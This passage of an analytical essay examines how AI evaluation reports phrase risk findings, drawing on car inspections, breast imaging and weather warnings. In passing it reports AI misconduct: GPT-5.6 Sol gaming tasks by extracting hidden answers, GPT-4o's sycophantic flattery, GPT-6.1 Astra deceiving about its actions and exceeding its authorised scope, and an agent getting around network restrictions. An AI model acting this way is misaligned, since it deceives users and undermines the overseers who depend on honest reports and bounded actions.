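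These exercises were better evidence than the benchmark score because a model without the capability would rarely succeed at them. Suppose that 60% of models at the Critical level would complete such an exercise, and only 1% of other models would. Success would then raise the probability that a model is at the Critical level from 21% to about 94%. Applying the definition still takes some judgement, because it requires "many" critical systems and OpenAI described work on one browser and one operating system. But outside experts could dispute a claim based on these exercises by examining what Astra did, and they could hardly do that with the statement of 7 August.

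### The double hedge in Gemini 4 Argon's report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) uses weaker wording. In the executive summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The three thresholds are the CCLs for help with cyberattacks and for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

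The sentence contains two hedges, "cannot rule out" and "approaching". Taken literally, it means that Google's evidence does not exclude the possibility that Argon, without safeguards, is getting near these levels. It leaves open whether Argon is near them or has already reached any of them, and it does not define how near counts as "approaching". An evaluator could have written it whether they thought the chance that the model was near a level was 10% or 90%.

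The definition of the stealth level already contains "cannot rule out", which adds a third hedge. For this level, the summary effectively means that Google cannot rule out that Argon is approaching the point at which Google could not rule out a danger, and it is hard to see how a reader could use that information.

Google had been much clearer in February, when Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL. The summary should likewise have included whether Argon had reached each level, if the tests could show this. Otherwise, it should have included the reason they couldn't, such as that the model had saturated the tests or recognised that it was being tested. Mowshowitz notes that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier models and finds the evidence on how much this matters mixed. His own summary describes Argon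 as "potentially crossing" key thresholds, which is a stronger statement than Google's.

Google seems to have taken the cyber risk seriously. According to The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, the company at first limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of what the model could do. But readers can't tell from this how likely Google thought the danger was, since limiting access would be reasonable even if the probability were fairly low.

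### When three numbers are better than one grade

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows another way to report an uncertain result. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the result in three ways.

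| Treatment of cheating attempts | Task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with hours of skilled work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

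If the limit were 16 hours, as in the earlier alert example, Sol would be below it by METR's usual method and far above it by the other two. Readers given only a single grade would not have known that the verdict depended on a scoring rule. The three values also show where more work would help. Running the same tasks again would narrow the intervals but not settle how to count the cheating, so METR would do better to build tasks that are harder to cheat on. If all three values had been on the same side of the limit, one grade would have been enough for most readers.

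Even without a reliable measurement, METR stated that it did not believe Sol met OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so readers can see that it does not depend on the unreliable measurement. Readers also have a reason for caution, because METR disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

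### The defence: acting before proof

The best argument for precautionary wording is that proof may come too late. Anthropic found that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. If developers had to prove that a model had reached the threshold before adding safeguards, a dangerous model could be in public use for months while they ran tests. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets" for Astra, and its stricter controls were in force for much of that time.

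OpenAI's Boaz Barak could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classing the model as High without definitive evidence.

If there is a 21% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, safeguards that would prevent the resulting harm are worth applying when the harm would cost more than about five times as much as they do. If the chance is 7%, the harm would have to cost more than about 14 times as much. The cost of a biological attack could easily exceed either threshold, so a developer may not need a precise probability to decide whether to apply safeguards against one.

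Precautions also have drawbacks, however. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, and it warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. When safeguards are this burdensome and the possible harm is less than catastrophic, the difference between a 7% and a 70% probability can change the right decision.

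### The objection: nothing can refute it

"Cannot rule out" is a claim about what the evaluators knew, so hardly any later event can prove it wrong. They can say they never claimed the model was dangerous if it turns out to be harmless, and that they gave a warning if it helps someone carry out an attack. An evaluator who gives a probability can more easily be shown to be wrong. If an evaluator gives each of 100 models a 21% chance of having a capability, about 21 of them should turn out to have it, and if 60 do, the estimates were poor.

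The precautionary step can be equally hard to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post on OpenAI's system card, says that any claim by OpenAI to meet its own security standard for High models would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". When outsiders can test neither the statement about the model nor the one about its safeguards, they have to take the developer's word for both.

Repetition makes the phrase even less useful. In August 2025, OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5's reasoning model as it had used about ChatGPT agent in July, and in February 2026 it was still treating new models as High for biology. Each of these judgments may well have been right. But if a developer would make the same statement about every strong model it releases, the statement doesn't help readers judge which model is the most dangerous, and it gives them little reason to pay more attention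 when the evidence gets worse. People will probably start to skip such warnings, as they do with alarms that sound every day, though these cases don't show whether they have.

A developer can accept both the defence and the objection, because the defence justifies the safeguards and the objection is to the wording. It can act on a 10% chance and publish that figure, or a range such as 5% to 30% if the evidence supports nothing narrower. The figure would be partly subjective, but so is the judgement that a capability cannot be ruled out. Developers may hesitate to publish a number that critics could later hold against them, but that accountability is much of the reason to ask for one.

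## Advisories: what they ask of the recipient and whether it is done

When evaluators pass a system but ask the recipient to watch or repair something, the finding is an *advisory*, regardless of its severity or their confidence in it. Suppose the shop's evaluators write in January that the refund assistant will probably exceed its 3% limit in about two and a half months. The assistant has passed, so it stays in service, and the warning helps only if somebody at the shop acts on it.

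### Britain's annual vehicle test

Most cars in Britain must pass an inspection called the MOT every year once they are three years old. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) sets the rules, and testers, mostly in private garages, inspect the cars. Since 20 May 2018 they have recorded what they find under four headings:

| Outcome | Meaning | Verdict | What the motorist should do |
|---|---|---|---|
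| Dangerous | An immediate risk to road safety | Fail | Stop driving the car until someone repairs it |
| Major | A defect that may affect safety | Fail | Repair it immediately |
| Minor | A defect with no significant effect on safety | Pass | Repair it as soon as possible |
| Advisory | A part that could become defective | Pass | Monitor it and repair it if necessary |

According to DVSA's *How the new MOT defect categories will work* (2018), a minor defect already exists, while an advisory means that a part will become defective soon. A fast-flashing indicator is a minor defect, and a tyre with 2 mm of tread, just above the legal minimum of 1.6 mm, is a typical advisory. Only the worn tyre is a pre-failure finding, though in both cases the vehicle passes and the motorist has something to act on.

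An advisory can concern something serious. Before the 2018 changes, testers could not fail a car for an oil leak. A tester who saw oil dripping onto a hot exhaust could only pass the car with an advisory, and could mark that advisory "dangerous". The new rules made bad leaks a reason to fail.

An MOT advisory has no deadline, and nobody checks whether the motorist has acted on it until the next test. But the motorist has a separate legal duty to keep the car roadworthy. Driving on a tyre worn below 1.6 mm is illegal even if the MOT certificate is still valid. Customers of an AI developer usually have no such duty, and often there is no fixed date for the next full evaluation.

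DVSA publishes anonymised test results that include advisories, so an analyst could match each advisory to the same car's next result and count how often a failure followed. That count could understate the advisories' accuracy, because some motorists fix the fault before the next test. Suppose 1,000 cars get a tyre advisory, 600 owners replace the tyre, and 300 of the other 400 cars fail on it a year later. Only 30% of the advisories came before a failure, but the tyre failed in 75% of the cases where the owner did nothing. An AI evaluator who wants to know whether past advisories were accurate would likewise need a record of which ones the developer acted on.

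### Why testers write their own advisories

Testers can choose most advisories from a list, but they have also been able to write their own, which DVSA calls manual advisories. Before the 2018 changes, DVSA visited garages and interviewed motorists to find out why testers wrote them. Its *Why we're changing manual advisories* gives three reasons.

Many testers couldn't find the right defect in the online system, even though it was often there. Others wanted to protect themselves from unfair criticism by customers or DVSA. Some wanted to help their customers by mentioning problems that the MOT does not cover.

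DVSA planned to remove the need for manual advisories by addressing each of testers' reasons for writing them. It would make the list easier to search and give testers a private space for observations that motorists would not see. Testers could still tell customers about other problems, but outside the MOT record. Most motorists in DVSA's research had not found the self-protective notes helpful.

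The post drew over 300 comments, many from testers who objected. One asked how he should warn a customer about a tyre bald on its inner edge, and DVSA replied that it would add advisories about tested items to the list where appropriate. Another argued that he could describe a fault more exactly in his own words than with the list. A motorist agreed with DVSA, complaining that garages use advisories to sell unnecessary repairs. People who comment on such a post are not a representative sample, but the testers had a point about unusual faults, since nobody can list every fault in advance.

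AI evaluators have similar motives. A new kind of misbehaviour may not fit any existing category, so evaluators need to be able to describe it in their own words. But an evaluator who fears blame for missing something may fill a report with warnings that nobody can act on. DVSA's idea of a separate place for defensive notes would suit AI reports quite well, provided the notes go to the developer and any regulator.

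### A medical advisory with a date

Radiologists use a stricter form of advisory for breast scans. In BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system, category 3 ("probably benign") is for findings with a cancer risk above zero but no higher than 2%. The patient has another scan after six months, and usually again at 12 and 24 months, instead of an immediate biopsy. If the finding grows or changes in a worrying way, the radiologist moves it to a higher category and recommends a biopsy.

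*Cancer Yield and Patterns of Follow-up for BI-RADS Category 3 after Screening Mammography Recall in the National Mammography Database* (Berg et al., 2020) covers 43,628 women in the United States who had agreed to follow-up scans instead of an immediate biopsy. Over two years, doctors found cancer in 810 of them. That is 1.86%, just within the category's stated limit. They found 58% of these cancers at or before the six-month scan.

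About 72.5% of the women still being monitored had that scan. The rest may have had it at a clinic outside the database, or not had it at all. So more than a quarter of the most important follow-ups are missing from the record, even when patients have a personal reason to return and a date for it.

Radiologists can state that a finding carries a risk below 2% because they have followed up many thousands of similar findings. AI evaluators cannot yet give such a figure in an advisory, but they could already do as radiologists do and set a fixed date for repeating the test.

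### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some warnings never become advisories because nobody records them as something to act on. This happened before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a model update before release. Automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI's own experts spent time talking to the model, a step informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product.

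The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The expert testers did not name sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good numbers. It launched the update, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

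The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also used such ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to flatter people for approval could do well in the test too.

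OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and a company that stopped every launch that felt slightly off might release very little. But without cancelling the launch, OpenAI could have given one person a week to find out what the testers were noticing, and a simple test for flattery might well have found it.

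Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give spot checks more weight. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates. These changes make it easier for a tester's concern to stop a launch. OpenAI does not say who must follow up a concern too weak to stop a launch, or by when.

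### The model OpenAI did not release

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of how the model behaved in internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

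Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, but had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. The two may be connected, since a model that tries harder to overcome obstacles can also go beyond its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

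None of these reports attributes harm outside the company to GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the OpenAI agent that got around network restrictions in training on 20 September was a different model. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny because of that incident and earlier ones, and it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra under less scrutiny.

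The finding stopped the release, so it was a failure rather than an advisory. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, OpenAI in 2026 could name the problem, compare the model with its predecessor, and judge both against some kind of standard. The press coverage does not specify that standard, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly the model missed it.

OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Acting on the finding before release therefore delayed the public product by weeks, a fairly modest delay for a finding of this kind.

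### How companies respond to outside findings

In both OpenAI cases, the people who found the problem worked for the company that could fix it. Outside evaluators have less influence. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies and governments act on these evaluators' findings. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026.

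The team identified 1,120 findings in these reports. It classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The team then looked for a specific, proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

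The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little better, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one of those cases.

The 86% figure may include problems that companies fixed without announcing the fix or without crediting the evaluator. A company might also have good reason not to disclose a safeguard that attackers could study. But even if companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of all those that met the criteria for significant risk, and outsiders could not tell which had been fixed.

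The study covers adverse findings in general and does not measure advisories separately. Companies probably act on advisories no more often, unless someone has a duty to follow them up, because there is less reason to act on a problem that has breached no limit. The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal arrangements for remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent.

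### An owner, a date, a re-test and a rule

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 describe such arrangements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the most detailed one, for audits inside companies that use AI to do AI research. One possible result is a "conditional pass", which here means a pass with compulsory repairs, not a result inside the guard band as in ILAC's usage. The manager responsible for the work gets a deadline and tells the auditors when the repair is ready. The auditors then return to check only that repair. For more serious findings, an executive becomes responsible. If a unit fails repeatedly, or a failure affects critical systems, the unit loses its authority to release software and must withdraw the affected releases.

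The table compares this proposal with the earlier cases.

| Case | Owner | Date | Re-test | What happens if the problem grows or nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT advisory | The motorist | None | The next annual test | The car fails if the part has become seriously defective |
| BI-RADS 3 | The patient and her doctor | Six months | A repeat scan | The radiologist recommends a biopsy if the finding changes |
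| Testers' unease about GPT-4o | None named | None | None | No rule |
| Conditional pass | The responsible manager | Set for each finding | An audit of the repair | The unit can lose its authority to release |

Suppose a repair to the refund assistant would take about a month. To finish before the assistant reaches its limit, the shop has to decide within six weeks whether to start. The January report makes the head of customer support responsible for deciding by that date. By then, long conversations are expected to make up about 19% of traffic, and the overall error rate is expected to be about 2.2%. The advisory therefore tells her to start the repair if the rate has passed 2%. If the repair has not passed a re-test a month later, a clerk must approve every refund in a long conversation.

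The re-test can be much smaller than the original evaluation. If long conversations make up a third of traffic, the assistant meets its limit when it fails in fewer than 9% of them and still makes no mistakes in short ones. If it fails in 8 of 200 long conversations, the 95% interval for its true failure rate goes up to about 7.7%, which is low enough. The evaluators should also test some short conversations, in case the repair has caused new errors there. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly proposes that a company document its corrections and the reasons for them, and that the verifier then run proportionate tests that also look for related regressions. A re-test should cover more than the fault someone set out to fix because one behavior can improve while another gets worse, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave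 up less easily but stayed within its scope less reliably.

An advisory's owner must be able to make the repair. The shop can send long conversations to a clerk, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends giving each party the findings about its own system, without the other's confidential information. An advisory that needs action from both companies should probably have two entries with separate owners, or each company may wait for the other.

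Escalation is the hardest part for an outside evaluator to arrange. NPR reports that these evaluators have a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess and no uniform rules to support them. They can't suspend a release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they could recommend a period for repairs and later assess whether the developer had dealt with the problem. If it had not, the evaluator could at least say so publicly, provided its contract let it publish. Some proposed contracts would include an exit clause, which might encourage developers to take part but would let them keep adverse findings from the public. Developers will sometimes accept stronger terms. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report gave METR non-public information and still let it publish without their approval.

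### Is this a failure under another name?

Developers may object that an advisory with a deadline and penalties is really a failure. The conditional pass partly supports this objection, because *Comprehension Audits* groups it with results that are "not a pass". A developer could reasonably complain that it was penalized despite meeting the limit.

The duties might also change what evaluators write. If an advisory costs the developer money, an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to leave it out. An evaluator who fears blame might instead attach a deadline to every small doubt. MOT testers complained that customers would get page after page about slightly corroded parts. A developer with 60 open advisories would similarly struggle to see which ones mattered.

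The best evidence against the main objection comes from breast imaging. In the study by Berg and colleagues, only 11% of the women who agreed to follow-up had a biopsy within two years. If "probably benign" had been another name for "suspicious", nearly all of them would have had one at the start. The women did have a duty to come back, but it was much lighter than the duty that follows a suspicious result, and most never had to do anything more.

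An AI advisory can work the same way if it first requires the developer only to re-test the product by a set date, while the product stays on sale. The developer should be able to close the advisory without a repair by showing in the re-test that the problem has stopped growing, or by giving good reasons why it no longer matters. Heavier consequences should follow only if the re-test result reaches a level set in advance or the developer misses the date, and the developer should know these terms from the start.

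This makes an advisory easier to accept, though the evaluator may still be tempted to leave things out. A rule that every result above the alert threshold gets an advisory would leave less room for bargaining. Doubts too vague to support a re-test could go in a separate list of observations that requires no response, but someone should still read it, given what happened with GPT-4o.

The objection is right about cases where a developer must repair a model before releasing it or continuing to run it. In those cases the model has failed, and the report should record a fail.

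## How readers misjudge severity and timing

An advisory with an owner and a date only works if the owner understands it. The shop's head of customer support might read "pass, with an advisory" in the January report and file it because she thinks nothing is wrong, or she might switch the refund assistant off that afternoon. Both would be mistakes, because the assistant is within its limit now but will probably exceed it in about two and a half months.

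Researchers have tested how thousands of people read graded warnings about weather and climate. The results suggest which mistakes readers of AI reports are likely to make, but not how often.

### Watch, advisory and warning

The US National Weather Service uses three main words in its alerts. A *watch* means a significant event is possible, a *warning* means one is happening or about to happen, and an *advisory* means a less significant event is happening or about to happen (National Weather Service, 2020).

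A weather watch differs from a warning in certainty and timing, while an advisory differs from a warning in severity. An MOT advisory is closer to a weather watch than to a weather advisory, because it concerns a part that is not yet defective.

The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification* (2018) reports seven surveys that a contractor, Eastern Research Group, ran in February and March 2018. They collected 7,492 responses from adults in areas exposed to winter storms, thunderstorms, tornadoes or floods. Each survey tested three terms. In the two winter surveys, people saw a term and chose one of three definitions. The table shows the answers of the 1,410 respondents to the winter survey in milder states, taken from the National Weather Service's *Support for the Hazard Simplification Project* (2019).

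| Term | A storm is possible and may threaten life or property | A storm is certain and may threaten life or property | A storm is certain but poses no direct threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storm watch | 70.6% (correct) | 18.6% | 10.8% |
| Winter weather advisory | 60.6% | 24.9% | 14.5% (correct) |
| Winter storm warning | 43.9% | 43.1% (correct) | 13.0% |

If people had guessed at random, about a third would have chosen the right definition of "advisory". Fewer than half that many chose it, so most people must have had a definite but wrong idea of the word. The 60.6% who chose the most common answer thought the storm was more severe and less certain than it was. Another 24.9% were right that the storm was certain but wrongly thought it threatened life or property.

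The survey probably exaggerates the error about severity. It offered no definition for a storm that was only possible and posed no direct threat, so anyone who understood "advisory" that way had to choose a definition that differed from their understanding on at least one of those points. The definitions covered certainty and severity but not when the storm would arrive, so any conclusion about timing has to be indirect.

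The result for "warning" is almost as worrying. The most common answer, at 43.9%, was that a winter storm warning meant a storm was only possible. People who believe that might wait to see what happens.

People identified other advisories correctly more often in some of the later surveys, where they saw a definition and chose the matching term. In those surveys, 44.4% correctly identified a coastal flood advisory and 42.6% a flood advisory. The hazards and states also differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new format. However, only 24.3% recognised a "significant weather advisory".

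Only 28.9% of people in tornado-prone states matched "tornado emergency", the term for the worst tornadoes, to its definition, compared with 70.6% for "tornado warning". Forecasters rarely use "tornado emergency", so people have little experience with it. Readers of AI reports had no experience with OpenAI's Critical level before Astra reached it.

### Stronger words and colours

The same surveys included an experiment on wording. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent the current terms or one of four alternatives, then described a hazard that grew or faded over four messages. After each message, respondents said what they would do, from nothing to full protective action. They then repeated the exercise with a different set of terms.

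At the advisory level, people chose more protective actions in response to "warning", "alert" or "level orange warning" than to "advisory". "Level red warning" did best at the warning level, and "notice" did best at the watch level.

These results show that wording changes how strongly people intend to react, but not that people understood the hazard better. An advisory covers less serious events, so someone who stays at home because of an "orange warning" about light snow may have overreacted. People were also responding to an imaginary storm, and they might do less in a real one.

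When a later message upgraded an "alert" to a "warning", people did not step up their response as they should have. They were more likely to respond properly if the first message had been a "notice", so the National Weather Service dropped "alert" from further testing. If an evaluator uses a dramatic word for a pre-failure finding, readers may likewise fail to step up their response when the model later breaches its limit and the report uses a stronger word.

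The agency then showed two of the wordings to about 400 people who use or issue its alerts, including emergency managers, broadcasters, forecasters and mariners. Most wanted colours on maps but not in the names of warnings. They said that "orange warning" would need explaining and could clash with other colour scales, such as the one for air quality. Radio listeners might hear "warning" and miss "orange". The focus groups always saw the colour option first, which may have made the second option look better, but the practical objections don't depend on the order.

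Readers of AI reports could easily misjudge severity because the same colour can mean different things on different scales. Yellow is the second most serious colour in the nuclear inspectors' scheme, but Shanghai AI Lab uses it for an early warning. A reader who knew only the nuclear scheme would think a yellow model was much closer to disaster than the laboratory meant.

### What the Weather Service decided about "advisory"

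After the focus groups, agency staff recommended dropping "advisory" from headlines while still sending alerts about lesser hazards. The National Weather Service's *Planned Major Change to NWS' Hazard Messaging Headlines* (March 2021) announced that this would happen no earlier than 2024, explaining that people often confuse "advisory" with "watch" and so misjudge how severe and how certain the weather is.

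"Watch" and "warning" would stay, but most advisories would get a plain description instead. The National Weather Service's *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* gives the example "SNOW: Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM". Readers learn what the hazard is, what it will do and when, without having to know how "advisory" ranks against the other terms. The rest of the message would keep its existing details, according to the National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Project*. The 2018 surveys did not test headlines like this one, so the evidence against "advisory" is stronger than the evidence for its replacement.

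The National Weather Service also found that some of its advisories were too mild. Its 2021 plan would have turned advisories for tsunamis and small boats into warnings, because the conditions could kill people. *Soliciting Comments on Transition to Plain Language Headlines within NWS Alerting System* (August 2023) kept that change for small boats but left the tsunami advisory as it was, pending more research. So people who associated "advisory" with a threat to life were wrong about winter weather but right about tsunamis. Readers can hardly learn what a tier means when the hazards within it differ this much.

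The 2023 notice also moved the change to 2025 at the earliest. In September 2026, the National Weather Service's *Transition to Common Alerting Protocol (CAP)* (2026) still referred to watches, warnings and advisories. The Mining Journal's *Area under winter weather advisory through Friday* (2026) reported an advisory for lake-effect snow around Marquette, Michigan, that November, more than five years after the agency announced it would drop the word.

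In a 2015 survey of nearly 4,500 organisations, about 30% had written the agency's alert terms into their policies or statutes, which makes the terms harder to replace. "Advisory" was the term least often included, and most respondents thought they could adapt to new terms within a year. AI developers' terms are much newer, so correcting them should be easier now than after contracts and regulations start to refer to them.

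### "Very likely" and the pull towards the middle

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses seven set phrases for probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "unlikely" means 33% or less. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public reads these phrases as the IPCC intends.

According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, over 11,000 volunteers across 24 countries and 17 languages read eight sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Most read "very likely" as around 70%. They generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones.

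The team also tested a version that printed the intended numbers beside the words. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the share of people who interpreted the phrases as intended rose from 27% to 40%, and it doubled for the most extreme phrases. People in different countries also agreed with each other more when they saw the numbers.

Printing the number in the sentence is a very small change that brings a large improvement, but about six in ten people still misread the sentence. One of the researchers told reporters that people let their opinions affect how they read. If so, a number leaves less room for opinion than a phrase does, but some people will discount the number too.

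A misreading of this size can change a decision. Suppose the shop would lose $5,000 if the refund assistant exceeded its limit in the spring, and an early repair costs $4,000. The evaluators write that a breach is "very likely", meaning 90%, which makes the expected loss $4,500 and the repair worth paying for. If the manager reads the phrase as 70%, she expects to lose only $3,500 and decides to wait.

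In material published by the IPCC (2016), Budescu advised its authors to print a numerical range beside each probability phrase and to narrow the range where they had good data. If "likely" normally meant 60% to 85%, for instance, an author with better evidence could write "likely (65%–75%)". This would suit evaluators, who often know more about some findings than about others.

Whether a phrase is worded positively or negatively may matter as well as the probability it expresses. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, criticise the IPCC's preference for negative terms such as "unlikely" over positive ones such as "a small probability". An evaluator could describe a 10% risk of a breach before July as "unlikely" or as "a small chance", but "unlikely" makes the risk sound easier to dismiss and less worth planning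 for.

### When a date needs a consequence

Even a precise date can mislead people who don't know what happens after it. On British food labels, a "use by" date is about safety and a "best before" date is about quality. People who confuse the two might throw away biscuits the day after their best-before date, treating a small loss of quality as a danger. It is a much worse mistake to eat raw chicken after its use-by date because old biscuits are fine.

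Both shoppers read the date correctly but misjudged the severity. The comparison does not show how common either mistake is, but an AI report could lead readers to make similar ones. If the January report said only that the assistant would probably "reach its limit in mid-April", one manager might expect a few more wrong refunds and another the collapse of the system. The evaluators should also say that the limit is a 3% error rate and that each error costs the price of an order.

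### Which errors the studies measured

There are at least five ways readers could misunderstand a finding about a risk that is not yet a failure. The weather and climate studies measured one of them directly and two partly, and the other two are inferences.

| Error | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Taking "pass with an advisory" as safe | None on a pass verdict; most people took "advisory" by itself to mean a threat | Inferred |
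| Taking a low tier as distant in time | 60.6% took a winter weather advisory to mean that a storm was only possible | Partly measured |
| Taking an early warning as a present failure | 29.4% took a winter storm watch to mean that a storm was certain | Partly measured |
| Ignoring repeated warnings | Some focus-group participants feared "warning fatigue" | Inferred |
| Reading an extreme probability as a moderate one | Most people read "very likely" as about 70%, not 90% or more | Measured |

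The head of customer support might well ignore a pass with an advisory, but the word "pass" is a more likely cause than "advisory". The winter survey suggests that readers take "advisory" seriously, since 85.5% of respondents connected it with a threat to life or property. However, a reader who wants to know whether she can keep using a product gets her answer from "pass" and has little reason to read further. This is a guess about AI reports, because nobody in the weather surveys saw a verdict of this kind.

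The second and third errors are only partly measured, because an event's likelihood doesn't determine its timing. A "possible" storm could be an hour away, and a "certain" one could be two days away. Still, people who think an event is merely possible probably feel less pressure to prepare at once. The results also show that one scale can produce opposite mistakes, since some people read the lesser alert as too uncertain and others read the earliest alert as too definite. Making every word stronger would help the first group but mislead the second further.

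A proper test of the fourth error would have to follow the same people through many warnings, some followed by harm and some not. The 2018 experiment included only four messages about each imaginary hazard. Its result for "alert" shows that an early message can weaken the response to a later one, but not that people stop listening after several false alarms.

Ignoring warnings is also not always a misreading. If only about one in five flagged models has a dangerous capability, as in the earlier example, a reader who has seen many flagged models turn out to be harmless may be judging the odds about right. She makes a mistake if she then ignores a warning that rests on much better evidence.

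### "Approaching" or "hit" in Gemini 4 Argon's documents

Google released two documents on Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026, a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Zvi Mowshowitz went through both for his newsletter, thezvi, and his account shows how a finding can change as people summarise it.

In the safety report's summary, Google says it cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is "approaching" three thresholds. Mowshowitz paraphrases the model card's safety summary as "cannot rule out various thresholds", with no mention of approaching them. If his paraphrase is exact, the card leaves open whether Argon has already reached the thresholds, which is a more serious possibility than approaching them.

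A headline saying that Google could not rule out that Argon had "hit" its thresholds would therefore fit the card, as Mowshowitz paraphrases it, but would go further than the sentence in the safety report. Blaming a journalist for the difference would be unfair if it began with Google. Mowshowitz may also have shortened the card's wording without meaning to change it. Either way, leaving out one word is enough to turn a pre-failure finding ("approaching") into a present failure ("hit").

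Most readers would also forget the qualifier in a headline. In "Google can't rule out that its new model hit danger thresholds", the phrase "hit danger thresholds" is much easier to remember than "can't rule out". Someone who repeats the headline a week later could sincerely say that Argon had reached the thresholds.

Google's sentence also makes severity hard to judge. It describes all three thresholds as "significant", Google's usual word for the lesser harm associated with a Tracked Capability Level, but two of them are Critical Capability Levels. A reader who knows this usage could conclude that all three belong to the lower tier.

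Google DeepMind (2025) explains that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so its new safeguards for Argon do not show that the model had reached one.

Readers should be able to clear up a vague summary by checking the full report, but Mowshowitz had trouble with that too. He called the layout of its table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing" and gave his own interpretation. He often found scores he had no way to interpret. He also complained that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead.

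This is one reader's opinion, written for people who enjoy his criticism. But he reads such documents regularly and was trying to explain this one. If he could not be sure what a table of thresholds meant, a hospital manager with half an hour to spare probably could not either.

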